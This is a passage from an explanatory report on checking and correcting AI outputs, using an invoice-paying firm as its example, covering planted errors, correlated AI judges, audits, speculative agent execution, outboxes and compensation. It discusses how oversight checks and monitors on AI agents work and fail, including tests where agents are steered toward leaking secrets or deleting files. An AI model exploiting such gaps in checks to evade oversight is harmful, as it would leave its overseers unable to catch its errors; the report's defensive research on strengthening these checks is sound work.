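Yin and colleagues show that under any scheme that is linear in the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Under any other rule based only on accuracy, such as a bonus for a perfect month, the payment still grows without limit, but the minimum they prove for the general case rises much more slowly. For a worker who values every euro equally, that minimum rises by half when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, compared with tenfold for linear schemes.

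These results depend on the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. A firm that could fine the clerk €50 for every missed error would create the same incentive with fines averaging 25 cents per invoice, though few employees would sign such a contract. The model also leaves out professional pride and the fear of dismissal. It explains why vigilance is hard to buy with a piece rate, but it doesn't imply that nobody will be vigilant.

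Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. For a small share of tasks, the firm replaces the AI's output with a wrong one whose correct version it knows, and pays the worker a bonus for catching it. With the same functions, planting errors in 5% of invoices and paying €10 for each one caught also makes the clerk catch half of all errors. The bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per invoice, however rarely the AI itself is wrong. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage.

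This works only if the clerk can't tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest slightly altering genuine outputs or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Before paying, the firm must also remove every planted error she misses, or it will send money to the wrong account.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model in which arbitrarily small differences in people's ability to verify can lead to sharply different behavior. Two clerks who perform almost equally well in training could therefore settle into very different habits at work. One clerk's results on planted errors may reveal little about the other's, so the firm should test each of them.

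### When correct advice leads to worse decisions

AI advice can make a decision worse even if the advice is right and the person who receives it is perfectly rational. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show this with the example of a doctor who can investigate a patient further before deciding whether to treat them. Treatment has a value of 3 for the 10% of patients with severe cases, 1 for the 30% with mild cases, and −3 for the remaining 60%, who have a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Not treating has a value of 0.

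Without AI, the doctor investigates because the treatment could help or harm the patient. Suppose she has an AI system that correctly classifies every case as severe or not. She treats the severe cases. In the others, the treatment is twice as likely to harm the patient as to help, and investigating further is no longer worth her effort, so she sends those patients home untreated.

| | Without AI | With AI |
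|---|---|---|
| Average value of the treatment decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of the doctor's investigation | 0.244 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The decisions get about 17.6% worse because the doctor no longer finds the mild cases she would have treated. Checking the AI's output would find no errors, because all its statements were true.

Whether this counts as harm depends on how you value the doctor's time. If the doctor puts the saved effort into other patients, the hospital may be better off overall. But the patient with a mild case is worse off, and so is a hospital that judges its doctors only by their decisions.

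Chen and colleagues prove that such a loss is impossible when there are only two possible states, such as "ill" and "healthy". Advice can then only make one state more likely and the other less so. With three states, it can settle one question so thoroughly that the person stops investigating another. They also show that where harmful advice exists, making advice more informative can first worsen decisions and then improve them. These results are theoretical, and how often such losses occur in hospitals is unknown. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a related model by Lu and Tomlin in which managers put less effort into their own demand forecasts once they have a prediction machine. Chen and colleagues recommend that organizations record how many follow-up tests and searches people carry out after receiving AI advice, as well as their final decisions.

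### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

A firm can avoid relying on tired clerks by having a second AI system check the first, but the second may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Human test takers would probably also agree more than chance predicts, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers.

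Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what such overlap does to a panel of AI judges. Each judge saw two responses and chose the better one, and the researchers compared the choices with reference answers. They express the loss of evidence as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built from five small models, ρ was about 0.21, so their votes carried as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was greater among leading commercial models:

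| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The majority vote of the three judges in the second row was barely more accurate than one judge alone. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. At these error rates, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority was right less often (68%) than the average judge (71%). Adding the small models brought more independent evidence but also more mistakes, so the mixed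 panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models on the first set.

Wrong reference answers may explain part of the high correlation, because good judges will all be marked wrong together when the answer key is mistaken. If 4% of the key were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors, their measured correlation would be about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference answers at random and found little change, but they report this for the small models, which were wrong so often that a few bad labels hardly mattered. The true correlation among the leading judges may therefore be lower than 0.56. Even so, a firm has little reason to treat their agreement as three separate confirmations.

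Using a different kind of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, and found that the two kinds tended to err on the same cases. Passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains. The paper tested two decision models, which its researchers consider too few to generalize from.

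The evidence a checker can consult probably matters more than who built the checker. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when AI evaluates AI without outside evidence, the result measures the models' internal states rather than whether the answer is true. A second model would need something like the supplier's own letter to notice a misread account number.

### What software checks certify

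For some errors, ordinary software is a better checker than either a person or an AI judge. A program that compares account numbers checks the last invoice of the day the same way as the first, even when errors are rare. The firm can run it on every invoice at almost no cost. A proof checker such as Lean is just as consistent over a thousand pages, which no human referee can be.

The price of this consistency is that a pass establishes something quite narrow:

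| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software test | The program gives the expected result in the cases tested | All other cases, and whether the expected result is the right one |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Bank's name check | The name belongs to the account | Whether the firm owes that payee any money |
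| Comparison with a cited source | The source contains the claim | Whether the source is right, and whether the reasoning built on it is sound |

Liu and colleagues make the last point about AI systems that retrieve and cite documents. The mismatch between OpenAI's Lean proof and its written Navier–Stokes paper is an example of the gap in the second row.

Human review covers more cases than tests do but misses more of the errors in them. Suppose tests catch every error in the 80% of cases they cover, while a reviewer catches 60% of errors of any kind. The tests then miss 20% of errors and the reviewer misses 40%. Together they miss only 8%, if the reviewer is as good at finding the errors that tests miss as any others. That assumption is optimistic, because programmers and reviewers often overlook the same cases. An AI agent that writes both the program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding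 into both.

A reviewer adds most by examining what the software does not check. For a formal proof, this means reading the definitions and the final statement instead of the individual steps. For tested code, it means checking whether the tests match what the customer wanted.

### A check can expire

Even a perfect check only establishes what was true when it was done. A clerk may confirm a supplier's account on Monday, the supplier may close it on Tuesday, and the firm may pay into it on Wednesday. A firm that checks outputs before using them has no verification lag, but it does have a gap between the check and the use. Security researchers call this fault *time-of-check to time-of-use* when a program checks a condition and then acts on it after it has changed.

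Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this fault in AI agents. They collected 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work, each with at least two steps. They judged by hand that the fault could occur in 56 of them, because the agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts as though it had not changed. It may occur much less often in practice, since things may seldom change in the few seconds between two steps. Their most effective defense combined the check and the action into a single operation, which cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. With all their defenses together, the share of runs containing the fault fell from 12% to 8%. For 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, which could easily be chance.

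A web page can also change between an agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have found this problem in ten open-source browser agents.

An approved action can become unacceptable before it is carried out, even without an attacker. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) simulated five systems that adjust themselves while running, such as a sensor network that changes its own settings. When it retested approved actions eight steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable, depending on the system. If a system acts every quarter of a second, eight steps take two seconds, which is quite an ordinary time for a language model to take to approve an action.

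Shraga and colleagues then gave each approval an expiry time, which is roughly

steps until expiry = distance from the limit / recent change per step

If the sensor network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, is losing 6%, and its loss rate has recently changed by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. After that, the system falls back on a safer action. This reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. The rule can still fail when conditions change suddenly, because it estimates future change from recent change. A rule that blocked most actions would also have few expired approvals, but in the sensor network, where the researchers examined this, the system performed as well on average with the rule as without it.

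An office can use the same idea with longer times. It might rely on one approval of a supplier's bank details for a month of small payments, but require a new check on the day of a large one.

Stored information needs an expiry time too, even if the record of its source is accurate. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines agents that save a belief with a link to its source document. When a newer document replaces that source, the belief is out of date even though the link is still correct. The clerk can use the link to work out where to look for a newer letter, but she finds it only if she uses one of her checks to look.

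### Accept, reject or send to the strong check

Most organizations can choose between a *weak check*, which is fast and takes few resources but is fallible, and a *strong check*, which is more reliable but takes more time and resources. An AI judge's score is usually a weak check, and an expert's examination is usually a strong one. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out how to combine the two. They also count running code as a weak check in most cases, because it verifies only narrow aspects of an output.

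In this framework, the weak check gives each output a score w between 0 and 1. The policy then accepts the output, rejects it or sends it to the strong check, whose verdict the framework treats as correct. A policy can accept wrong outputs, reject right ones or waste money on strong checks.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the score is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct. The best policy then has two thresholds. It rejects outputs that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to the strong check.

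To see why, suppose a strong check costs €2, accepting a wrong output costs €100 and rejecting a right one costs €20. For an output with score w, the average costs are:

- Accepting costs 100 × (1 − w).
- Rejecting costs 20 × w.
- The strong check costs 2.

Accepting the output is cheapest if w is above 0.98, and rejecting it is cheapest if w is below 0.10. Between these values, the firm should pay for the strong check.

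Calibration alone doesn't make a weak check useful. If 80% of outputs are correct, a program that gives every output a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but the firm would have to send them all to the strong check at €2 each. Another calibrated program might give 80% of outputs a score of 0.99 and the rest 0.04. The firm could then accept the high scores and reject the low ones without any strong checks, at an average cost of €0.96 per output. Kiyani and colleagues call the tendency to give scores close to 0 or 1 *sharpness*.

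### Why confident cases also need strong checks

Real scores are often poorly calibrated, and they can get worse when the outputs change. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that adjusts the thresholds as results come in. The user sets a target such as α = 5%, the largest share of wrong outputs that the policy may accept. Whenever a strong check finds a wrong output, the algorithm moves the upper threshold:

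- If the output scored above the threshold, the threshold rises by an amount proportional to 1 − α, here 0.95.
- If the output scored at or below the threshold, the threshold falls by an amount proportional to α, here 0.05.

The upper threshold's movements balance when 5% of wrong outputs score above it. The lower threshold adjusts similarly to limit the share of correct outputs that the policy rejects.

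This would fail if the algorithm never sent confident cases to the strong check. If the weak check started giving high scores to a new kind of mistake, the policy would accept every one without a strong check, and the algorithm would never detect the problem. The algorithm therefore also sends a small random share of confident cases to the strong check. If it sends each case with a probability of 5%, it gives each result 20 times the weight to account for the cases it did not send.

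Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay close to their targets without any assumption about the outputs or the quality of the weak check. How close depends on the number of wrong outputs so far. With 5% of confident cases sent to the strong check, their formula guarantees an error rate within about five percentage points of the target, at 95% confidence, only after some 70,000 wrong outputs. The invoice firm, with ten errors a day, would take decades to reach that number. The guarantee covers the worst case, though, and in the experiments the running error rates settled near the target of 15%.

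The researchers tested the algorithm on competition-style mathematics problems, where a language model proposed complete solutions, and on small Sudoku puzzles, where it proposed one digit at a time. The Sudoku results show the trade between accuracy and cost:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Error targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
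| Error targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Error targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, the algorithm solved almost as many puzzles as the policy that always used the strong check, while using 46% fewer strong checks. Even that policy left more than half of the puzzles unsolved, because a check that rejects a wrong digit doesn't supply the right one.

The savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems. On these, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks when it used the strong check every time. The weak scores were less sharp on these problems, so each gain in accuracy required a roughly proportional increase in strong checks. A firm can therefore expect to save the least on its most difficult work.

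The error targets are also averages over all outputs. If one supplier's invoices account for 5% of the wrong readings, the policy could accept all of those wrong readings and still meet a 5% target. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because their policy uses only the score, not the output's subject. A firm can reduce the problem by setting separate thresholds for handwritten invoices, new suppliers or large sums, though each threshold must then be learned from fewer results.

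### When there is a fixed number of strong checks

Thresholds determine how many strong checks the firm needs, but the clerk may have time to check only 100 of the day's 1,000 invoices. If she picks them at random, she will examine one of the ten misreadings on average. If a quick test can pick out 100 invoices of which 8.2% are misread, and she checks those instead, she will examine about eight.

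Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, analyzes how much such ranking can achieve when an organization screens K items cheaply and verifies the best B of them. Beyond what random selection would give, the information gained grows at most in proportion to

√(J × K × B)

where J measures how much the screening reveals about which items are worth verifying. Screening four times as many items can therefore double the extra gain from the same number of strong checks, even if the screening is poor. But this requires that some items stand out clearly. If the scores rarely take extreme values, screening more items adds very little.

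According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, an AI system costs less to supervise if it is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. A system that reads typed invoices almost perfectly but struggles with handwriting may be easier to manage than one that makes fewer errors but could make them anywhere.

### Random audits and what they can't show

People who check only the outputs that look suspicious can't learn how many errors the rest contain. To estimate that, they have to check some of the rest at random. If the true error rate among the rest is e, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. So if they check n outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

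| Random outputs checked without finding an error | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 outputs would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time. Finding one error in 300 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%.

The bound assumes that the clerk recognizes every error in the sample. If she misses 40% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n, so finding no errors in 300 invoices supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 1.7%. The firm can estimate how many errors she misses by planting some in the invoices she checks.

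Audits reveal much less about rare, severe errors. Suppose that one invoice in 100,000 has a misplaced decimal point that costs the firm €10 million. The average loss is €100 per invoice, the same as from ordinary misreadings if the firm recovers nothing. But a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including such an invoice. The clerk would need about 300,000 clean checks to support a rate below one in 100,000, which is more than the 250,000 invoices the firm pays in a year.

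The firm can do better by sampling according to how severe an error would be. If the clerk checks every payment above €100,000 and a random sample of the others, she will check any payment with a misplaced decimal point of this kind, however rare such errors are. She can still overlook the error, and she needs to anticipate the danger, since an error might be severe for a reason other than the size of the payment. Sampling also can't reveal a fault that has not yet occurred. If the provider updates the AI model on 1 October, 300 clean invoices from September are weak evidence about the payments that follow.

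## Acting provisionally and undoing what proves wrong

Some errors get past every check, and some checks finish only after the result has been used. A firm can still limit the damage by treating an early result as *provisional*, which means using it but marking it as unverified and making sure it can be withdrawn. For example, a program might prepare a payment right away but send the money only after someone has confirmed the account number. Once the money has been sent, the firm needs some other way to undo or offset a mistaken payment.

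### Working ahead on a guess

Computer processors often guess which instruction comes next, start work on it, and discard the work if the guess was wrong. This is called speculative execution. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents, which spend much of their time waiting for an answer before they can take the next step.

Their method pairs a slow, authoritative Actor with a fast Speculator. The Actor can be a powerful language model, an outside service or a person, and the Speculator is usually a smaller model or the same model with less time to reason. The algorithm repeats these steps:

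1. The agent works out its next request from the current state of the task. If it has already sent this request in advance, it waits for the result and moves on to the next step.
2. Otherwise, it sends the request to the Actor and asks the Speculator for one or more guesses at the answer.
3. For each guess, the agent works out what it would request next if the guess were right, and sends that request immediately.
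4. When the Actor answers, the agent updates the task with the real answer. If this leads to a request it has already sent, it keeps that one and discards the others. If not, it discards them all and continues as usual.

In chess, this means preparing replies to the opponent's most likely moves while the opponent is thinking. If the opponent makes one of those moves, the reply is already under way.

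The method assumes that a guess has some chance of leading to the right next request, even if it does not match the real answer word for word. It also assumes that the agent can send several requests at once, and that the wrong ones either have no visible effect outside the system or can be rolled back. The agent can therefore start work before the real answer arrives, but makes no lasting changes until then.

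The agent ends up with the same result as if it had waited, including any errors. A match shows only that the Speculator's output was the same as the Actor's, which may be wrong. If the invoice firm's slow model misreads an account number and the fast model makes the same mistake, their outputs will match and the firm will have the wrong payment ready sooner.

### How much time a guess can save

Ye and colleagues calculate that, over a long task, the share of time saved approaches

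p / (1 + p) × α / (α + β)

Here p is the chance that at least one guess leads to the right next request, and α and β are how many answers per second the Speculator and the Actor can give. The second fraction is 0.9 if the Speculator takes one second on average and the Actor takes nine, and 1 if the Speculator is instant.

The first fraction is the share of steps whose request the agent has already started. Even with perfect guesses, it cannot exceed one half, because the algorithm makes no new guesses during a step it started in advance, so the following step gets no head start.

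| Chance of a useful guess | Largest saving with an instant Speculator |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 100% | 50% |

The formula seems to overestimate the savings when response times follow an exponential distribution, which is the case it is meant to describe. If two requests each take exactly 10 seconds, running them together saves 10 of the 20 seconds. But if their times vary independently and exponentially around an average of 10 seconds, the longer one takes 15 seconds on average, so running them together saves only 5. That would halve every saving in the table, to about 18% at 55% accuracy. The 50% ceiling still holds, because overlapping two requests can't save more than the time of the shorter one, which is at most half the total.

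In chess games played by GPT-5, three guesses included the right move 54.7% of the time and saved 19.5% of the total time on average. These figures come from only five runs, and the time saved varied a good deal with how busy the model provider was. In a simulated online shop, the Speculator correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the requests the agent would need to make. For questions that required several Wikipedia searches, three guesses included the right request up to 46% of the time.

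Guesses can be much less accurate than this. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a single guess at a time on six sets of tasks and required an exact match. Without memory of earlier tasks, the guesses were right only 12.5% to 20.5% of the time. When the Speculator could consult records of earlier tasks and its own wrong guesses, the best result was 40%, on repetitive chores in a simulated home. The best results on the other five sets ranged from 17.4% to 33.8%.

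Pursuing more guesses raises the chance that one is right, but it costs more. Ye and colleagues' cost formula implies that, with an instant Speculator, an agent pursuing three different guesses with a combined accuracy of 55% uses about 2.6 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The researchers reduced the extra cost in chess by pursuing only guesses they estimated to be more than 50% likely to be right.

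Li and colleagues let the agent send advance requests only if they read information without changing it. This rule is sensible, but a read-only request can still disclose information. If the Speculator wrongly guesses that the agent will search for a customer's name, the outside search service receives a name the agent had no reason to send, and discarding the search result doesn't undo that disclosure.

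### Running tools in a private copy

Coding agents spend much of their time waiting for tests and other tools, many of which change files. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, let such an agent run these tools early in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own view of the files. Any changes stay in the sandbox until the agent's main model asks for the same action. The program then commits the result only if four conditions hold:

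- The action is exactly the one that the main model has now requested.
- Everything the action read is still the same, and any file it looked for and didn't find is still missing.
- The recorded result has the required standard form, without details such as running times that differ from one run to the next.
- The program can still apply the action's changes to the real files.

Suppose the program checks the syntax of a file in advance, but the main model then edits that file. The early result fails the second condition, so the program discards it and runs the check again. An edit to a file the check didn't read wouldn't invalidate the result.

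TomasuLLM commits results in the order the main model requests the actions, even if the tools finish in a different order. It doesn't run actions early if they send something over a network, have irreversible effects, or depend on things it can't track. It also doesn't run guessed file edits early, because the content of an edit depends on the information the main model has gathered so far.

TomasuLLM made the agent 1.31 times as fast on 100 real programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks, and 1.27 times as fast on 18 very long programming tasks. This reduced the time taken by roughly 21% to 26%. The agent solved 41.7% of the SWE-bench tasks both with and without TomasuLLM.

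The gain depends on the share of time spent on tools. In one long task, tools took only 3.6% of the time, so hiding all the tool time could make the agent at most 1.04 times as fast. At the other extreme, a task that spent 74% of its time on tools ran 2.07 times as fast.

Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 cases from the long tasks and found no result that the program had wrongly accepted. Using the 3/n rule for random audits, they conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below 0.075%. But the cases come from only 18 tasks, and one undetected fault could affect many actions in the same task, so the true rate is less certain than this bound suggests. In a separate test, they introduced 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after the tool had read it, and the program handled all 20 correctly.

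This speed requires more hardware. Guessing took 0.9 times as much graphics-processor time as the main model, and the sandboxes used 56% more processor time. A company could use the extra graphics processor to serve almost one more user instead, so the method makes most sense when one person is waiting for an urgent result.

*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler condition. Its program, AOSpec, accepts an action it ran early only if the agent requests the same action and the files are still at the version the action started from. Any committed change to the files therefore invalidates the early work, even if the action never read the changed file. The advantage is that the program can compare two version numbers instead of tracing everything an action read.

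AOSpec also concentrates on slow tools. In the records that Chen and colleagues examined, the 17% of tool calls that lasted at least a second accounted for 97% of tool time. The program therefore ranks its guesses at a tool's answer by multiplying the chance of being right by the time the tool is likely to take. A 10% chance of saving 60 seconds ranks above a 90% chance of saving one second, because it saves six seconds on average instead of 0.9.

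It can also run a slow action several steps early without guessing the steps in between, as long as those steps leave the files unchanged. Guessing every step would rarely work, since the chance of getting them all right fell from 20.9% for one step to 1.2% for five.

AOSpec saved 11.8% of the total time with a model that took 20 milliseconds per token and 32.5% with one that took one millisecond. When a model answers faster, tools take up a larger share of the time, so hiding their delays helps more. The evaluation used recorded tasks instead of live agents, so every method faced the same steps, but this left out surprises that might arise in live use. It also excluded inputs and effects outside the file system. A change in a remote database wouldn't change the file version, so a file version check cannot safely be used for an action that depends on such a database.

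### Holding outside actions until commit

A program that can't safely send a payment early can still prepare it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent changes files only in a private copy, called shadow state. Messages, payments and other outside actions wait in an outbox.

At the end of a task, Cordon validates the task as a whole. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the approved outside actions. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels the actions.

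Looking at the whole task can reveal dangers that don't show in any single step. For example, an agent investigating a service failure might read a log that contains a secret key, summarize the log, and prepare a message to the staff on duty. Each step is routine, but together they could disclose the key. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the log, so it can stop the message before it leaves the outbox.

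Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks designed to end in harm, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the harmful action went ahead in all 45. Cordon stopped it every time, while versions of existing defenses stopped it in 14 tasks, missed it in 26, and detected it too late in five. The researchers built those versions themselves and designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the results are good evidence that Cordon works on its intended problem but weak evidence about unfamiliar dangers.

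On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents with Cordon succeeded about as often as agents without it. But on the 45 risky tasks, waiting for approval raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when users approved everything.

An outbox creates time for verification but doesn't verify anything. A payment to a misread account number could satisfy every rule about permissions and secrets, since paying suppliers is the agent's job. Somebody still has to compare the number with outside evidence before the program releases the payment.

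Sometimes allowing time for checks delays nothing. Suppose the invoice firm's bank processes all payments at 4 p.m., and the AI system has prepared the day's 1,000 payments by 9 a.m. The clerk has seven hours to check the riskiest ones and cancel any that are wrong.

### Restoring an earlier state

Some actions can take effect immediately because a later one will replace them. Ye and colleagues tested this with a setting that controls how Linux divides processor time between programs. A fast model changed the setting every second, while a slow model took 10 to 15 seconds to choose a value, which then replaced the fast model's latest choice. This fully counts as early reliance because the computer ran on unconfirmed settings.

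With both models, 95% of operations finished within 38 milliseconds on average, compared with 54 milliseconds with the slow model alone. The fast model alone reacted quickly but settled on a worse value. A poor choice slowed the computer only until the next choice replaced it, so acting early had little downside.

Other actions require a snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier state. Programmers often use Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, to return to one after a mistake. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with three ways of using Git, in 15 trials based on five scripted agent failures:

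| Method | Median rollback time | Median number of differences left | Trials in which the task could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

`git restore` and `git reset` leave behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. `git clean` deletes those files, but in one of five scripted failures it didn't restore altered file permissions. A programmer who checks only the tracked files can therefore think a rollback is complete when it isn't.

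Cordon's whole recovery took longer than Git's (179 milliseconds compared with 100 to 111) because Cordon does more bookkeeping beforehand. The difference hardly matters when an agent has just spent several minutes on a task.

Restoring a snapshot can also erase changes that other people made after it was saved. Suppose an agent wrongly adds €50 to a customer's balance of €100, and the customer then pays in €20. The balance is now €170. Restoring the saved €100 would erase the customer's deposit, while subtracting €50 gives the correct €120.

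### Offsetting an action with another one

The subtraction is an example of *compensation*, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem applied this idea to long database tasks in 1987 under the name *sagas*. A saga divides a task into steps, each of which commits immediately and has its own compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the program compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

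A saga doesn't keep records locked the whole time it runs, so other people can use them before it finishes. But they can also see and use results that the program later cancels. A saga therefore gives up some of the protection of an ordinary database transaction in exchange for shorter waits.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds compensation into the tools that agents use. Each tool that changes something has three parts: prepare, execute and reverse. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, the prepare part saves the database's structure and contents, because the deletion command alone isn't enough to reconstruct them.

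CoAgent uses these reversals to coordinate agents that work on the same system at the same time. It assigns the agents an order at the start, and the final result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. If an earlier agent's write arrives after later agents have made conflicting writes, CoAgent can undo those writes, apply the earlier agent's write, and then restore the later ones on top of it.

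When an agent changes information that another agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the agent that read it, which then decides what part of its work to repair. In one test, one agent was repairing services that ran a faulty software version while a second agent copied one of those services for a trial release. The second agent had read the version before the repair, so its copy contained the faulty one. After the notification, the second agent replaced only the version and kept the rest of its work. The two agents finished in 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when they worked one after the other and 63.7 seconds when a conflict forced the second agent to start again.

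Lyu and colleagues ran ten trials on each of ten pairs of tasks:

| Method | Speed relative to one agent at a time | Token use relative to one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Lock records while an agent uses them | 1.04× | Not given overall |
| Start again after a conflict | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× |

CoAgent's results were correct about five percentage points less often than when the agents worked one at a time. Agents that worked together without coordination produced a correct result in only 13% of trials. The researchers chose tasks to create conflicts, so the figures measure how well the methods handle conflict but not how often agents run into it.

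In five of the 100 trials with CoAgent, an agent received notice of a change but misjudged whether it affected the agent's task. The agent's decision about what to repair was also an unverified AI output, so an office that lets an agent correct its own mistakes should check important corrections as it would the original work.

In a separate test on 71 tasks, an AI system that builds tools for the other agents created 12 tools that change things, and all 12 had a reversal that could run. A reversal that runs may still not restore everything. An engineer could check by running the tool and then its reversal on a copy of the system, and comparing the result with the original.

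CoAgent treats sending outside mail and making payments as unrecoverable. It blocks these actions until every agent earlier in the order has committed, so that a late change won't require undoing them. An agent can still pay the wrong account after this wait if the account number is wrong.

### One invoice payment

Suppose the invoice firm uses both an outbox and compensation, and the AI system misreads one digit of the account number on a €10,000 invoice.

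At 9 a.m. on Monday, the system prepares an entry in a private copy of the accounts and puts a payment order in the outbox. The program confirms that the supplier exists, that the amount is within the agent's limit, and that nobody has already paid the invoice. None of these checks would reveal the wrong digit. If the clerk spots it now, she can easily delete the entry and cancel the order.

The clerk doesn't get to this invoice before the bank's deadline, so at 4 p.m. the program makes the accounting entry final and sends the payment order to the bank. On Wednesday, she compares the account number with the supplier's letter and finds the mistake.

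The firm can't roll the payment back, but it can compensate for it. The clerk asks the bank to recall the money, adds a correcting entry to the accounts, and removes the wrong number from the supplier's file. She keeps the original accounting entry because the payment did happen, and the firm needs a record of it while it tries to recover the money. She then pays the supplier using a number she has checked.

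With the same recall cost and recovery rate as before, the mistake costs the firm €1,200. Finding it before 4 p.m. on Monday would have cost almost nothing. A firm that can't check everything before the deadline should therefore first check the payments that would be hardest to recover, allowing for how likely each is to be wrong.

If the program crashes after sending the order but before recording that it did, it may send the order again when it restarts, and the firm may pay twice. Attaching the same unique identifier to both attempts lets the bank recognize the repeat, if its system supports this. Cordon retries an outside action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through. Otherwise, it leaves the case for audit or compensation.

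### Actions without a true inverse

A correction can reduce the harm from an outside action without restoring the earlier situation:

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a file | Discard the private copy | Restore the saved version |
| Deleting a database | Cancel the command | Restore a backup, if one exists |
| Sending a message | Remove it from the outbox | Send a correction |
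| Disclosing a password | Cancel the message | Change the password |
| Disclosing medical data | Cancel the message | Ask the recipient to delete the data |
| Paying the wrong account | Cancel the order | Ask for the money back |

If nobody has used a disclosed password yet, changing it can prevent its use. Medical data can't be changed this way, and the firm can't be certain that a recipient who agrees to delete it has deleted every copy. A refund depends on the recipient or the bank, and the supplier may have charged a late fee in the meantime.

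Delay can also make compensation less useful. A correction sent one minute after a message may arrive before anyone has read the original, but one sent the next day may reach a customer who has already canceled an order because of it. To predict how much it can recover, a firm needs to measure how long it actually takes to discover an error after acting. A recall that usually works within an hour may be of little help if the clerk takes two days to find the error.

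Other people may also have acted on the mistake already. In a database, a cascading abort can cancel uncommitted transactions that used a failed one's data, but a firm can't cancel its customers' decisions. If an agent wrongly announces that a product is out of stock, the firm can correct its website within seconds. But it can't make a customer return a replacement she has already bought elsewhere, and it can warn the shops that repeated the announcement only if it knows which ones did.

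## Limiting how far an undetected error can travel

A firm can also limit in advance how far an undetected error can spread. It can require a check before certain actions, limit how much can depend on unchecked outputs, or keep a record of where each output went. All of these measures take time or money, and each can fail in a different way.

### Checks that block and checks that run alongside

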